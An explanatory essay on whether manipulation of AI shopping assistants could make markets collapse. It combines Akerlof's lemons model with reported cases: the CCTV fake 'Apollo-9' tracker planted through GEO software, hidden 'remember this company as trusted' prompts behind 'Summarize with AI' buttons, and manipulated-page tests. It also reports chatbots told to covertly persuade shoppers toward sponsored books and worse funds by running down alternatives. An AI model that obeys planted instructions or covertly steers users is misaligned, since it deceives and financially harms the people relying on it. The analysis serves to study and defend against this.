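# Can seller manipulation of AI recommendations make a market collapse?

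## How hidden quality can make a market unravel

Seller manipulation of AI recommendations is anything a seller does to make an AI assistant recommend its product for reasons unrelated to the product's quality. These assistants answer questions about what to buy, use or do, for a person or another program. Economists have studied a related problem, adverse selection, since 1970. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they pay only for average quality, and sellers of good products may find that price too low and leave. Their departure lowers the average quality, so the price falls again and more sellers leave. The market can unravel until only bad products remain or nobody trades. The theory is fairly exact about when this happens, so we can ask whether manipulated assistants could cause it.

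An AI assistant stands between buyers and sellers, and sellers write much of what it reads. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement for software tools. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) needs data from a shopping site, finds several tools that offer it, and chooses among them by reading their descriptions. The vendors write those descriptions, or have their own agents write them, so a few lines of text determine which vendor gets paid. Asking a chatbot for a quiet dishwasher is similar, except that the chatbot draws on web pages, reviews and shop listings, and the person sees only its answer.

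That gives sellers a strong reason to influence the assistant. A shopper who might have compared ten sellers' pages may hear only two or three names from an assistant, and a seller who changes those names reaches everyone who asks the same question. Generative engine optimization (GEO), named after the older practice of search engine optimization, means writing or placing content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. GEO can be honest, as when a manufacturer publishes accurate noise measurements in a form that an assistant can easily quote. It becomes seller manipulation when the content wins the recommendation for a product that does not deserve it.

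### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained adverse selection with the example of used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a defective car. An owner who has driven a car for a while has a good idea of its quality, but buyers can't tell good cars from lemons. Both therefore sell for the same price, which reflects average quality. Owners of good cars would get less than their cars are worth, so they tend to keep them. Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, but thought the analogy incomplete because people can presumably tell good coins from bad, whereas only the seller knows a used car's quality.

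With many grades of car, each fall in price drives out the best remaining cars, which lowers the price again. Suppose that quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, and that a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer. If the price starts at 1.5, the value to a buyer of the average car, owners of anything better than 1.5 withdraw. The average quality of the rest is 0.75, so buyers now offer about 1.13. More owners withdraw, and the next offer is about 0.84. The price falls by a quarter each round, and there is no price at which anyone trades.

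A market can unravel when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Akerlof showed that if car owners knew as little about their cars as buyers do, trade would go ahead at a price based on expected quality. The harm from unequal knowledge goes beyond what cheated buyers overpay, because "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market." In his example, no cars sell, which wastes an average of half a unit of value per car.

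Honest sellers cannot solve the problem just by being honest. When buyers judge goods by their average quality, a seller who offers better goods raises the average for everyone and keeps almost none of the benefit. A seller who offers worse goods likewise spreads the harm across all sellers. Similarly, when an assistant recommends a good product, buyers trust all of its recommendations a little more, including those that other sellers obtained by manipulation.

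Akerlof used cars as his example because they are easy to picture, and he did not claim that the used-car market had vanished. His statistics came from health insurance, where buyers know more about their own health than the company does. A 1956 survey of American families found that 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31 percent of those over 65 did, although demand for health insurance rises with age. This fits his account but doesn't prove it, since older people also tend to have less money. Most markets with hidden quality survive, which Akerlof attributed to the institutions that develop around them, such as guarantees, brand names, restaurant and hotel chains, and professional licenses.

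### What a buyer can find out, and when

How long a buyer stays ignorant of quality depends on the product. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers learn their quality, and Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added a further class, the credence good. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, use clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by drinking it. With a credence good, the buyer cannot judge even afterwards whether it was the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a broken-down car that needs only an adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine, the car runs, as it would have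 after the adjustment, and the owner notices no difference except in the bill. Some economists also use the term for properties that a buyer never observes, such as whether a farmer grew food organically.

Akerlof's car seller knows the quality of the product, but the seller of a credence good, such as a mechanic, also knows what the customer needs. Chiu and Karni (2020) stress in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that such a seller provides the diagnosis and the cure together. An assistant does the same when it tells a user what kind of insurance to have and then names a policy. Users may also be unable to judge the assistant itself. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Life Gives You AI* that people often cannot verify the quality of an AI system before or after using it.

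For search goods, a manipulated recommendation only wastes some of the buyer's time, provided that the buyer inspects the product. A bad seller of experience goods can sell to each customer once, and its later sales depend on whether word gets round. In experimental markets described in a report published by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, sellers who could not get a bad reputation sold only poor-quality goods. The prospect of repeat business was too weak an incentive to change that, but requiring truthful advertising or labeling was enough. Buyers of bad credence goods do not warn others, because they do not know that the goods are bad.

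### A threshold for manipulation

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the Nobel prize in economics that Akerlof shared, simplifies the argument to two qualities, which suits recommendations well. Suppose a good product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to make, while a bad one is worth 20 and costs 10. An assistant recommends products, and the manipulation share m is the fraction of its recommendations that point to a bad product because of seller manipulation. It makes no other mistakes.

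A buyer who knows m but cannot see which recommendations sellers have manipulated expects to receive

100 × (1 − m) + 20 × m = 100 − 80m

and will pay no more than that. Good sellers need at least 70. They stay as long as 100 − 80m is at least 70, which means as long as m is at most 30/80, or 37.5 percent. Once more than three recommendations in eight are manipulated, the best price that a buyer would sensibly offer no longer covers the cost of a good product.

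Write H for the value of the good product to the buyer, L for the value of the bad one, and c for the cost of making the good one. Good sellers leave when

m > (H − c) / (H − L).

The numerator is the gain from trading a good product, and the denominator is what a buyer loses by getting a bad one instead. A market can withstand a lot of manipulation if margins are high and bad products do little harm, but very little if either condition fails.

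| Case | H | L | c | Good sellers leave when m exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 20 | 70 | 37.5% |
| Good quality costs less | 100 | 20 | 40 | 75% |
| Good quality costs more | 100 | 20 | 90 | 12.5% |
| Bad product nearly as good | 100 | 60 | 70 | 75% |
| Bad product does harm | 100 | −200 | 70 | 10% |

If the bad product is worth at least 70 to the buyer, good sellers never leave, because even a buyer certain of getting it would pay enough to cover the cost of the good one. In the last line, the bad product does harm that the buyer would pay 200 to undo, such as liver damage from a dietary supplement, and good sellers leave once more than one recommendation in ten is manipulated.

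These thresholds are generous because they assume that competition pushes the price up to the product's average value and that buyers do not mind risk. If buyers insist on paying at least 10 less than the average value, they pay at most 90 − 80m, and good sellers in the starting example leave when m reaches 25 percent.

The cost of the bad product does not appear in the formula, but it determines how hard bad sellers try to win recommendations. At m = 20 percent, the price is 84. A good seller earns 14 on each sale and a bad one earns 74, so the bad seller can spend five times as much on winning the next recommendation and still make money. Unless something limits manipulation, m is unlikely to stay at 20 percent. When quality has only two grades, the market undermines itself because manipulation is most profitable while trust is high, and each success reduces that trust.

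### Three ways it can turn out

The effect of manipulation on a market also depends on the share of bad products in the whole category, which determines how well a buyer would do without an assistant. If one product in four is bad, a product picked at random is worth 80 on average. With m at 10 percent, a recommended product is worth 92 on average, so buyers discount the recommendation but still do better by following it.

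If m rises to 25 percent, the recommended product is worth 80, the same as a random pick, so the recommendations no longer provide any information about quality. Trade continues because 80 still covers the good sellers' cost of 70. Each purchase is worth 12 less than in the earlier state, but nobody leaves the market, so the loss would not show up in sales figures.

In a category where half of the products are bad, a random pick is worth 60 to a buyer, and good products cannot sell at that price. The assistant makes trade in good products possible. While m stays at 10 percent, buyers pay up to 92 and good sellers do well. When m passes 37.5 percent, good sellers leave, and buyers cannot fall back on choosing for themselves. In the starting example, the bad product still sells for 20 or less because it costs only 10 to make. If it were worth only 5 to the buyer, all trade would stop.

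An AI assistant that loses its value makes a market collapse only if the market could not have functioned without it. Where buyers managed tolerably before assistants existed, a corrupted assistant can at worst make informed buyers go back to buying as they did before.

### Four conditions for unraveling

Four things have to hold together before good sellers leave:

- Buyers know or suspect that sellers manipulate recommendations.
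- Buyers cannot tell which recommendations are manipulated.
- Buyers lack another source of information about quality.
- Good sellers cannot survive on the pooled price, the single price that buyers pay when good and bad products look alike.

If buyers trust every recommendation, the market does not collapse, and they pay 100. Good sellers earn 30 on each sale, as they would without manipulation, and bad sellers earn 90. If half of the recommendations are manipulated, half of the buyers pay 100 for something worth 20, so buyers lose an average of 40 per purchase. If they knew about the manipulation, good sellers would leave, and buyers would pay 20 for a product worth 20 and lose nothing. The total gain from trade, including sellers' profits, is larger when buyers are deceived, but it comes at the deceived buyers' expense. It averages 20 per sale, against 10 when only bad products remain.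 Good sellers lose the customers whom manipulated recommendations divert, and a small firm with high fixed costs might close as a result, but the price it can charge does not change.

The formula depends on the share of recommendations that buyers believe are manipulated, not the true share. If one recommendation in ten is manipulated but buyers think half are, good sellers leave a market that was mostly sound. Buyers may well misjudge this share. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants could hand tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to AI systems from a pool that contained some bad ones. Without information about the individual systems, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common, and they corrected little of this over successive rounds.

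If buyers can spot manipulated recommendations, the good product again sells for 100 and the bad one for 20. Imperfect detection can also keep good sellers in the market. Suppose that half of 100 recommendations are manipulated, well above the threshold, and that buyers recognize and discard half of the manipulated ones. Of the 75 that remain, 25, or a third, point to bad products. The price then recovers to about 73, which is enough for good sellers to stay.

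Another source of information works in a similar way but costs money. Suppose an independent test reveals a product's quality for 10. With m at 50 percent, a buyer who tests recommended products until a good one turns up needs two tests on average and spends 20, which leaves 80 to pay for the product. Akerlof described a credit market that depends on such knowledge. Banks in India's large cities charged 6 to 10 percent interest in the 1960s, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 percent. An outsider who borrowed in the city to lend in the village would have attracted the people least likely to repay. The moneylender knew his neighbors, so he could lend safely and charge the higher rates.

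A market unravels when good sellers can no longer survive on the pooled price. The same amount of manipulation can therefore be harmless in one trade and cause another to collapse. A good seller with unusually low costs may stay in the market after the others have left.

### Why good sellers cannot just say so

A seller with a good product who faces the pooled price would like to announce its quality, but the announcement is cheap talk, a claim that is free to make and that nobody can check. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when the better-informed side has its own interests, it reports only a range in which the truth lies. The report can be more precise the closer the two sides' interests are.

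*Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky's (2024) lecture for economics students at MIT, gives a version that can be solved by hand. Quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants an estimate that matches it, and the adviser wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount b. If b is 0.1, the adviser can credibly report only whether quality is above or below 0.3, and the listener estimates 0.65 or 0.15 accordingly. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 wants the listener to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those two estimates, so lying gains nothing. Once b reaches 0.25, no report is believable.

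A seller who wants the sale whatever the product is like has interests still further from the buyer's. When the speaker always wants the same action, Wolitzky notes, the only stable outcome is "babbling", in which the speaker's words have no connection with the truth and the listener rightly ignores them. Wolitzky also describes a seller who earns the same from either of two products. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also benefits the buyer, so the buyer can believe the advice even though the seller could lie without penalty. By the same reasoning, buyers could believe an assistant that earns an equal commission on everything it recommends. Wolitzky is unsure how robust such results are, because a slight preference for one product might be enough to decide what the speaker says.

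Nearly the opposite happens when others can check sellers' claims. If sellers can stay silent but cannot lie, the seller with the best product shows proof of its quality, which gives the next best a reason to do the same, until buyers can infer that a silent seller has the worst product. MIT lecture notes present this "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. Economists also call this process unraveling, although it reveals quality. Erlei and colleagues point out that it is often incomplete, because sellers select flattering facts, hide others or make their disclosures too complicated to follow. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and being unable to lie as two ends of a continuum. Most real sellers fall somewhere in between, able to lie but facing some penalty for it.

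When nobody can check a seller's claim, a good seller can still do something that a bad seller would not find worth copying. Economists call this a signal. Michael Spence worked out the idea for job applicants, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains it using the same two qualities as before. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, but they can see education, which takes productive people less effort. If employers expect educated applicants to be productive and pay them more, productive people study and the others don't, so the expectation proves correct even if the courses taught nothing useful. This is called a separating outcome because the two groups behave differently. If employers instead attach no meaning to education, nobody studies and everyone receives the average wage. This is called a pooling outcome, and it is equally stable.

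A signal separates good sellers from bad ones only if it costs a bad seller more than they gain by lying, and a good seller less than they gain by being believed. In the starting example, a bad seller gets 100 if buyers take them for a good one and 20 if buyers know the truth, so they gain 80 by lying. A good seller makes a profit of 30 if buyers believe them, and otherwise leaves and makes nothing, so they gain 30 by being believed. The signal must therefore cost the bad seller more than 80 and the good seller less than 30, which no flat fee can do. At a fee of 25 both kinds of seller would pay, and at 50 only the bad ones would, as long as buyers trusted the signal.

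Good sellers can set themselves apart through an action that costs bad sellers more. Suppose a seller guarantees to refund the full price of 100 if the product fails, and that good products fail one time in twenty and bad ones nine times in ten. The guarantee costs a good seller 5 per sale on average and a bad seller 90, which satisfies both limits. It does so only if the buyer notices the failure and can make the seller pay. Buyers of a credence good cannot tell that it failed, and a seller who closes the shop before the complaint arrives never pays the refund.

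## The fake fitness tracker that chatbots recommended

In the worked example, good sellers leave once more than 37.5 percent of an assistant's recommendations are manipulated. Whether real markets could reach that level depends on how often sellers try to influence assistants and how easily they can do it. Chinese state television tested how easily on March 15, 2026. Every year on World Consumer Rights Day, the broadcaster CCTV runs the 315 Gala, a prime-time show that names dishonest businesses. The 2026 show featured chatbots recommending a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, that did not exist.

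### From an invented product to a recommendation

An industry insider made up the tracker for CCTV in one afternoon, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media. Its implausible features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The insider used a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System, which anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site. The program wrote articles and reviews, attributed them to invented customers and experts, and posted them online.

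According to GMT Eight's *In‑Depth Analysis Of The “GEO Chaos” Exposed On 315* (2026), the first recommendations appeared within two hours of publication. Eleven more fake reviews followed three days later, and two chatbots then ranked the Apollo-9 prominently. Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (2026) gives a slightly different account, in which two mainstream chatbots recommended the tracker within hours of the first dozen or so articles.

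The demonstration shows that the trick can work, but not how often it does. It was also an easy case, because there were no honest pages about the Apollo-9 to contradict the planted ones. But the method also seems to work for real products with famous competitors. *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), describes an obscure liquor brand that used small websites to publish claims that it outscored Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's best-known liquors. Several AI platforms then listed it among the country's top ten.

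### Why repetition works

Many chatbots search the web when asked a question and compose their answer from the pages they find. Planted articles change those pages but not the underlying model, according to GMT Eight. After the broadcast, Alibaba said that the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected. That may well be true, but a shopper could still have received the bad advice.

The trick works because agreement between sources is normally good evidence. Suppose an independent reviewer wrongly praises a bad tracker one time in five. Five independent reviewers would all make that mistake only once in 3,125 cases, so five good reviews are strong evidence. If one seller wrote all five, they are no better evidence than a single review by the seller, which is very weak evidence. An assistant that cannot identify who wrote the pages treats both cases alike. Li Chaozhuo, a cybersecurity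 professor cited by Caixin Global, says that a model cannot reliably determine whether agreement across sites reflects a real consensus.

A seller can praise its own product whether or not it is good. A large number of reviews used to be better evidence, because one seller could hardly write them all, but GEO software has made it easy to do so. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told the Beijing Youth Daily that the next stage may be "synthetic consensus", in which AI systems write articles, other AI systems find and repeat them, and the copies look like many separate sources.

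ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports a similar experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, in which AI models recommended an invented company in up to 100 percent of test runs. About half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice. A shopper therefore learns little from seeing a name disappear on the second try, since the names of real companies disappear too.

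### What a place in the answer costs

Chinese vendors sell GEO services openly on shopping sites such as Taobao and JD.com. The China Media Project, citing the news site Sixth Tone, gives prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. One vendor told CCTV it had served more than 200 clients in a year, and guaranteed them a top-three place on any AI platform. Lv, in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, quotes another that charged 3,600 yuan per keyword per quarter and promised results within seven working days. These are sales pitches, and nobody has checked how often the vendors deliver.

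Even so, the prices are low compared with what a bad seller stands to gain. In the worked example, a bad seller makes a profit of 74 per sale and a good seller makes 14. If those figures were in yuan, a bad seller would recover the price of a 3,600 yuan contract after 49 extra sales, and a good seller after 258. The clients the Beijing Youth Daily describes fit this pattern. Many are small or new brands that cannot afford the big advertising platforms. Makers of health products, therapy devices and cosmetics are especially keen, because their margins are high and their industries have few settled standards.

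The trade extends beyond shopping. A GEO executive told Caixin Global that listed companies meet with vendors before their earnings announcements to shape what chatbots tell investors. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter, and vendors promise that 80 to 90 percent of investors who ask a chatbot about the results will see the company's preferred version. Some clients also pay to plant damaging claims about competitors.

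Nobody knows how big the whole business is. Lv cites the research firm iiMedia, which valued the worldwide GEO industry at $11.3 billion in 2025, while Caixin Global cites another firm's forecast of $7.3 billion for 2031. Both figures presumably include honest GEO. 第一财经日报's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026), from the Chinese business press, reports that seven in ten medium-sized and large companies had put GEO in their marketing budgets by September.

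The founder of one GEO company told CCTV that every business loves the service and hopes its competitors will not use it. Each seller gains by manipulating, whatever the others do, but all of them lose if buyers stop trusting assistants.

### After the broadcast

China had no specific rules on GEO when the show aired, and Cheng quotes experts who wanted new legislation. Regulators have so far relied on existing law. The internet regulator made "AI data poisoning" a priority in a campaign against the misuse of AI. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that a district regulator in Beijing fined a GEO company 50,000 yuan in June for advertising an invented quality score of 99.6, a 49 percent market share and a 99 percent renewal rate. In October, Shenzhen's regulator imposed the same fine on a company that had made up industry ratings and spread them across social media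 so that AI systems would cite them.

These fines are small. A vendor with 200 clients, each paying 3,600 yuan for one quarter, would take in 720,000 yuan, more than fourteen times as much. China now also has voluntary standards for the industry. According to *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026), they cover vendor contracts, pricing and manipulation.

The legal scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that existing law is adequate for the crude cases. A company that invents a ranking has advertised falsely whether or not any chatbot ever repeated it. A campaign is harder to deal with when every article is roughly true but the whole is one-sided. To show that such a campaign changed a chatbot's answers, a regulator needs repeated tests over time, since a single answer proves little. Deleting the original articles may not be enough, because other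 sites have copied them.

AI companies at first played the problem down. ByteDance said its chatbot Doubao was unaffected. Some companies have since added defenses. Tencent's Yuanbao filters what it retrieves in several stages, and Alibaba is testing a fact-checking feature in Qwen. An official of the China Advertising Association told the Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek ranks government sites, brands' registered websites and central state media first, ranks licensed local and trade media second, and treats personal accounts without a news license as high-risk.

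Ranking sources should make manipulation more expensive, since personal accounts are the cheapest place to publish. But a GEO vendor told the same newspaper that it already pays news websites to carry its articles, because chatbots give those sites more weight. The defense therefore depends on the websites refusing false articles. It also puts honest small companies at a disadvantage if no news outlet has written about them. Some of the people who recommend ranking sources also stand to gain from it. A manager at the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said that the scandal was good news for established media, and the China Media Project sees the campaign against "AI poisoning" as partly a way to tighten the Party's control over what AI systems say.

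The broadcast told a national audience that sellers manipulate chatbots, so it could have met the first condition for unraveling, that buyers know or suspect manipulation. It is unknown whether people then used or trusted chatbots less. The coverage quotes worried experts and a few uneasy users, but gives no figures for use or trust before and after the broadcast. Indirect evidence suggests that sellers did not expect people to stop asking chatbots for recommendations. The Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the trade in manipulating chatbots had never paused and that the exposure had made it better known. Vendors had mostly just changed their wording, and now offered to improve a brand's "cognitive accuracy" in AI models.

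### Hidden instructions and fake shops

The Chinese cases show how the trade works, but not how common manipulation is. One count comes from Microsoft, whose security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days. In February 2026 they reported about 50 different hidden promotional prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the user's own assistant with a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

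Unlike the Apollo-9 method, this one changes only one person's assistant. That person could discover it by asking a second chatbot, a check that might have missed the Apollo-9 because two chatbots had recommended it. All of the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some may have good products, in which case their prompts would not add to the manipulation share m. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It says the effect varies between assistants, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

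In September 2026, Podqi, a company that sells brand protection, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy them and whether they had regional websites. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 percent recommended it as a place to shop, 34 percent listed it without comment, and 9 percent warned the shopper.

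Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds, and that the share with risky sites fell from 12 percent to 7 percent. Podqi counted as risky any shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a scammer might later take over. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24 percent of its answers with risky sites. Risky sites were most common in answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery, at 16 percent, and some chatbots made up regional shops that the brand had never had. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and its goods as trustworthy.

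Other tests with narrower definitions find lower rates. The security company Netcraft asked how to reach a brand's online services and counted only links to sites that attackers controlled. Its report, *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, reports such links in 1.7 percent of 2,905 answers, most often from Perplexity.

### Tests of attacks and defenses

*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a manipulated page sways a model. The researchers wrote 600 shopping questions about six kinds of product, such as baby monitors and office chairs, and used ChatGPT's shopping tool to collect candidate products and pages about them. For each question, they chose products that suited the shopper poorly, replaced one seller's page with a misleading version, and left every other page truthful. They tried 22 types of manipulation, including false claims, omitted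 drawbacks and sales material that posed as independent advice. For comparison, they also wrote an honest page in the same format.

The table gives the share of tests in which the poorly suited product reached the model's top three, averaged over the eight most realistic types of manipulation. In the last column, the model had to list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking the products.

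| Model | Honest page | Manipulated page | Manipulated page, with evidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 79.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 78.3% | 39.1% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7% | 90.9% | 73.2% |

The most effective type of manipulation raised the rate by 83.2 percentage points. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was the most resistant, but its rate still rose from 4.6 to 72.6 percent. One misleading page among truthful ones was enough, so a seller may not need to produce as many articles as CCTV's insider did. However, the test gave the model that page directly, whereas a real seller first has to get the chatbot to find it.

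The evidence check was the best of five simple defenses. Telling the models to ignore any commands in the pages barely helped, because most of the manipulation was false evidence rather than commands. Asking the models to justify their choices with citations made two of the three more likely to promote the bad product. In a closer look at Gemma's answers, the product reached the top three in 93 percent of those that overlooked its decisive flaw and 59 percent of those that recognized it.

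Another approach is to find manipulated text and demote it. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to score each listing for persuasive devices such as false urgency or attacks on named rivals. The system caught 89.6 percent of texts that imitated step-by-step reasoning and 96.2 percent of fake reviews, but wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of honest texts. If these errors fall at random and each search compares ten listings, about one search in nine would demote an honest seller.

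The system did worse on ordinary web pages, which are much of what chatbots read, catching only half of the reasoning texts and 77 percent of the reviews. It also missed manipulation that made the listing look more relevant without arguing for the product. The attackers in the test did not know about the defense, but real ones eventually would. Almost all of the work relied on a small OpenAI model from 2024.

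Susceptibility also varies widely between current models. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models in 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37 percent of runs, though Claude Opus never did.

### How close this comes to the threshold

Manic's 37 percent is the chance that a model falls for a fake deal it is shown. It is close to the worked example's 37.5 percent only by coincidence, because m also depends on how often shoppers' questions lead to a manipulated page. Roughly, m is the share of questions that manipulation reaches multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. If a manipulated page succeeds 78 percent of the time, as with Qwen in Wen and colleagues' test, m reaches 37.5 percent once such pages turn up for 48 percent of questions. With the evidence check, the success rate drops to 39 percent,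 and sellers would have to reach 96 percent of questions to get the same m. These estimates probably overstate the danger, because they count a place in the top three as a recommendation and treat a poorly suited product as equivalent to the bad one in the example.

Podqi's rates are a more direct comparison. About 9 percent of all answers contained a risky site, and 57 percent of those recommended it, so roughly one answer in twenty recommended a risky shop. That is far below the 37.5 percent threshold for the bad product in the example. But a fake shop is worse than that product, and the threshold for a harmful product was only 10 percent. TechSpot describes copies of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm that appeared in ChatGPT's shopping results, took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. Perplexity's rate of 15 percent is above the 10 percent threshold, but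 it includes sites that Perplexity only mentioned or warned against. If 57 percent of its risky answers were recommendations, as in the test overall, the rate would be between 8 and 9 percent.

The comparison is only a rough guide. Podqi counted risky sites, so its figures may be too low because they leave out real shops that paid for flattering fake rankings. They may also be too high, since some risky sites got into answers through chatbot mistakes rather than seller manipulation. Podqi wrote the questions itself and did not record what real shoppers asked or lost. It also sells protection against the problem it measured, which gives it a reason to choose questions and definitions that produce high numbers.

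Some markets can also be much worse than the average. Podqi found risky sites about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, which have fewer genuine pages to outweigh the fakes. Many of GEO vendors' most eager clients make health devices and cosmetics, which have high margins and claims that buyers struggle to check. In those categories m could be well above the average, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

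## Chatbots that steer shoppers toward sponsored products

A seller who wants a place in a chatbot's answer can plant articles on the web, as CCTV's insider did, or pay the company that runs the chatbot. Paying is also manipulation if it wins a recommendation that the product doesn't deserve. But the company loses business if people stop trusting its chatbot, so it has a reason for restraint that outside sellers lack. Manipulation makes good sellers leave only if buyers know about it or suspect it. Several experiments have tested whether shoppers notice when a chatbot steers them, and what they do when they find out.

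### Sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly picked one book in five to be "sponsored", so the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without labeling them. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. One version listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. Another had instructions to persuade shoppers to take the sponsored books. A labeled version had the same instructions, but shoppers read a warning beforehand and saw the word "Sponsored" next to the promoted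 books. A covert version had instructions to persuade shoppers without letting them notice.

The last column of the table shows how accurately participants could name the promoted books afterwards. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
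| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Covertly persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A shopper choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book 20 percent of the time, so placing sponsored books at the top made little difference, while persuasion made a large one. If the shoppers who ignored the persuasive chatbot took sponsored books at the random rate, about half of all shoppers must have chosen one because of the chatbot's persuasion. The five models did not differ significantly.

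Only 22 percent of shoppers who used the persuasive chatbot and 15 percent of those who used the covert one reported any bias. Those who noticed it usually identified the promoted books correctly.

The chatbots steered shoppers mainly by making the alternatives look worse. They attached warnings to the other books or described them blandly, and these two tactics were the most closely associated with shoppers choosing a sponsored book. The link may not be entirely causal, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation. The chatbots rarely made outright false claims, so a regulator checking their statements one by one would have found little to object to. GEO campaigns made of roughly true articles pose the same difficulty.

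The result for the labeled chatbot is the hardest to reconcile with the theory of unraveling. Shoppers knew that the chatbot was promoting books and could see which ones, so they had good reason to discount its advice. More than half still chose a sponsored book, and the difference from the unlabeled chatbot could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label shows shoppers which product is promoted, but not that the chatbot's arguments, including its doubts about the other books, are part of the sales pitch. Shoppers also had little to lose, since a sponsored book was as likely to be good as any other.

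After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 percent kept it, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and offered the choice again. The share who kept the book hardly changed in the search group and fell by 3 percentage points among users of the neutral chatbot. Among users of a persuasive chatbot, it fell by about 5 points from about 38 percent, so roughly one in eight of those who had kept the book gave it up. Salvi and colleagues had predicted no change.

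That reaction is much milder than what it would take for a market to unravel, but the test was weak. Most participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so they can't have cared much about the book. They also shopped only once, so the study couldn't show whether people who have found out about the steering stop using the chatbot or refuse to pay full price for what it recommends. Either response would put a market in danger.

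### Worse products and higher prices

The sponsored books were random, so the experiment did not show whether a chatbot can persuade people to choose a worse product. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with two funds that followed the same index but charged different fees. Each provider took a fixed fee from every purchase and a percentage of the final value. For example, provider A might charge 1 per purchase and 4 percent at the end, while provider B charges 4 and 1 percent. Someone who invests 50 each month does better with A and someone who invests 200 does better with B, however the index performs, so each investor has a right choice even though it is hard to see.

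Compared with no advice, a chatbot raised the share of people who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. These effects were as large when the researchers presented the chatbot as the bank's own and disclosed the bank's financial interest. Human advisers on commission also steered people toward the worse fund, but the bank's chatbot was 13.6 points more effective. The gap was smaller, but remained, when the human advisers were financial advisers by profession.

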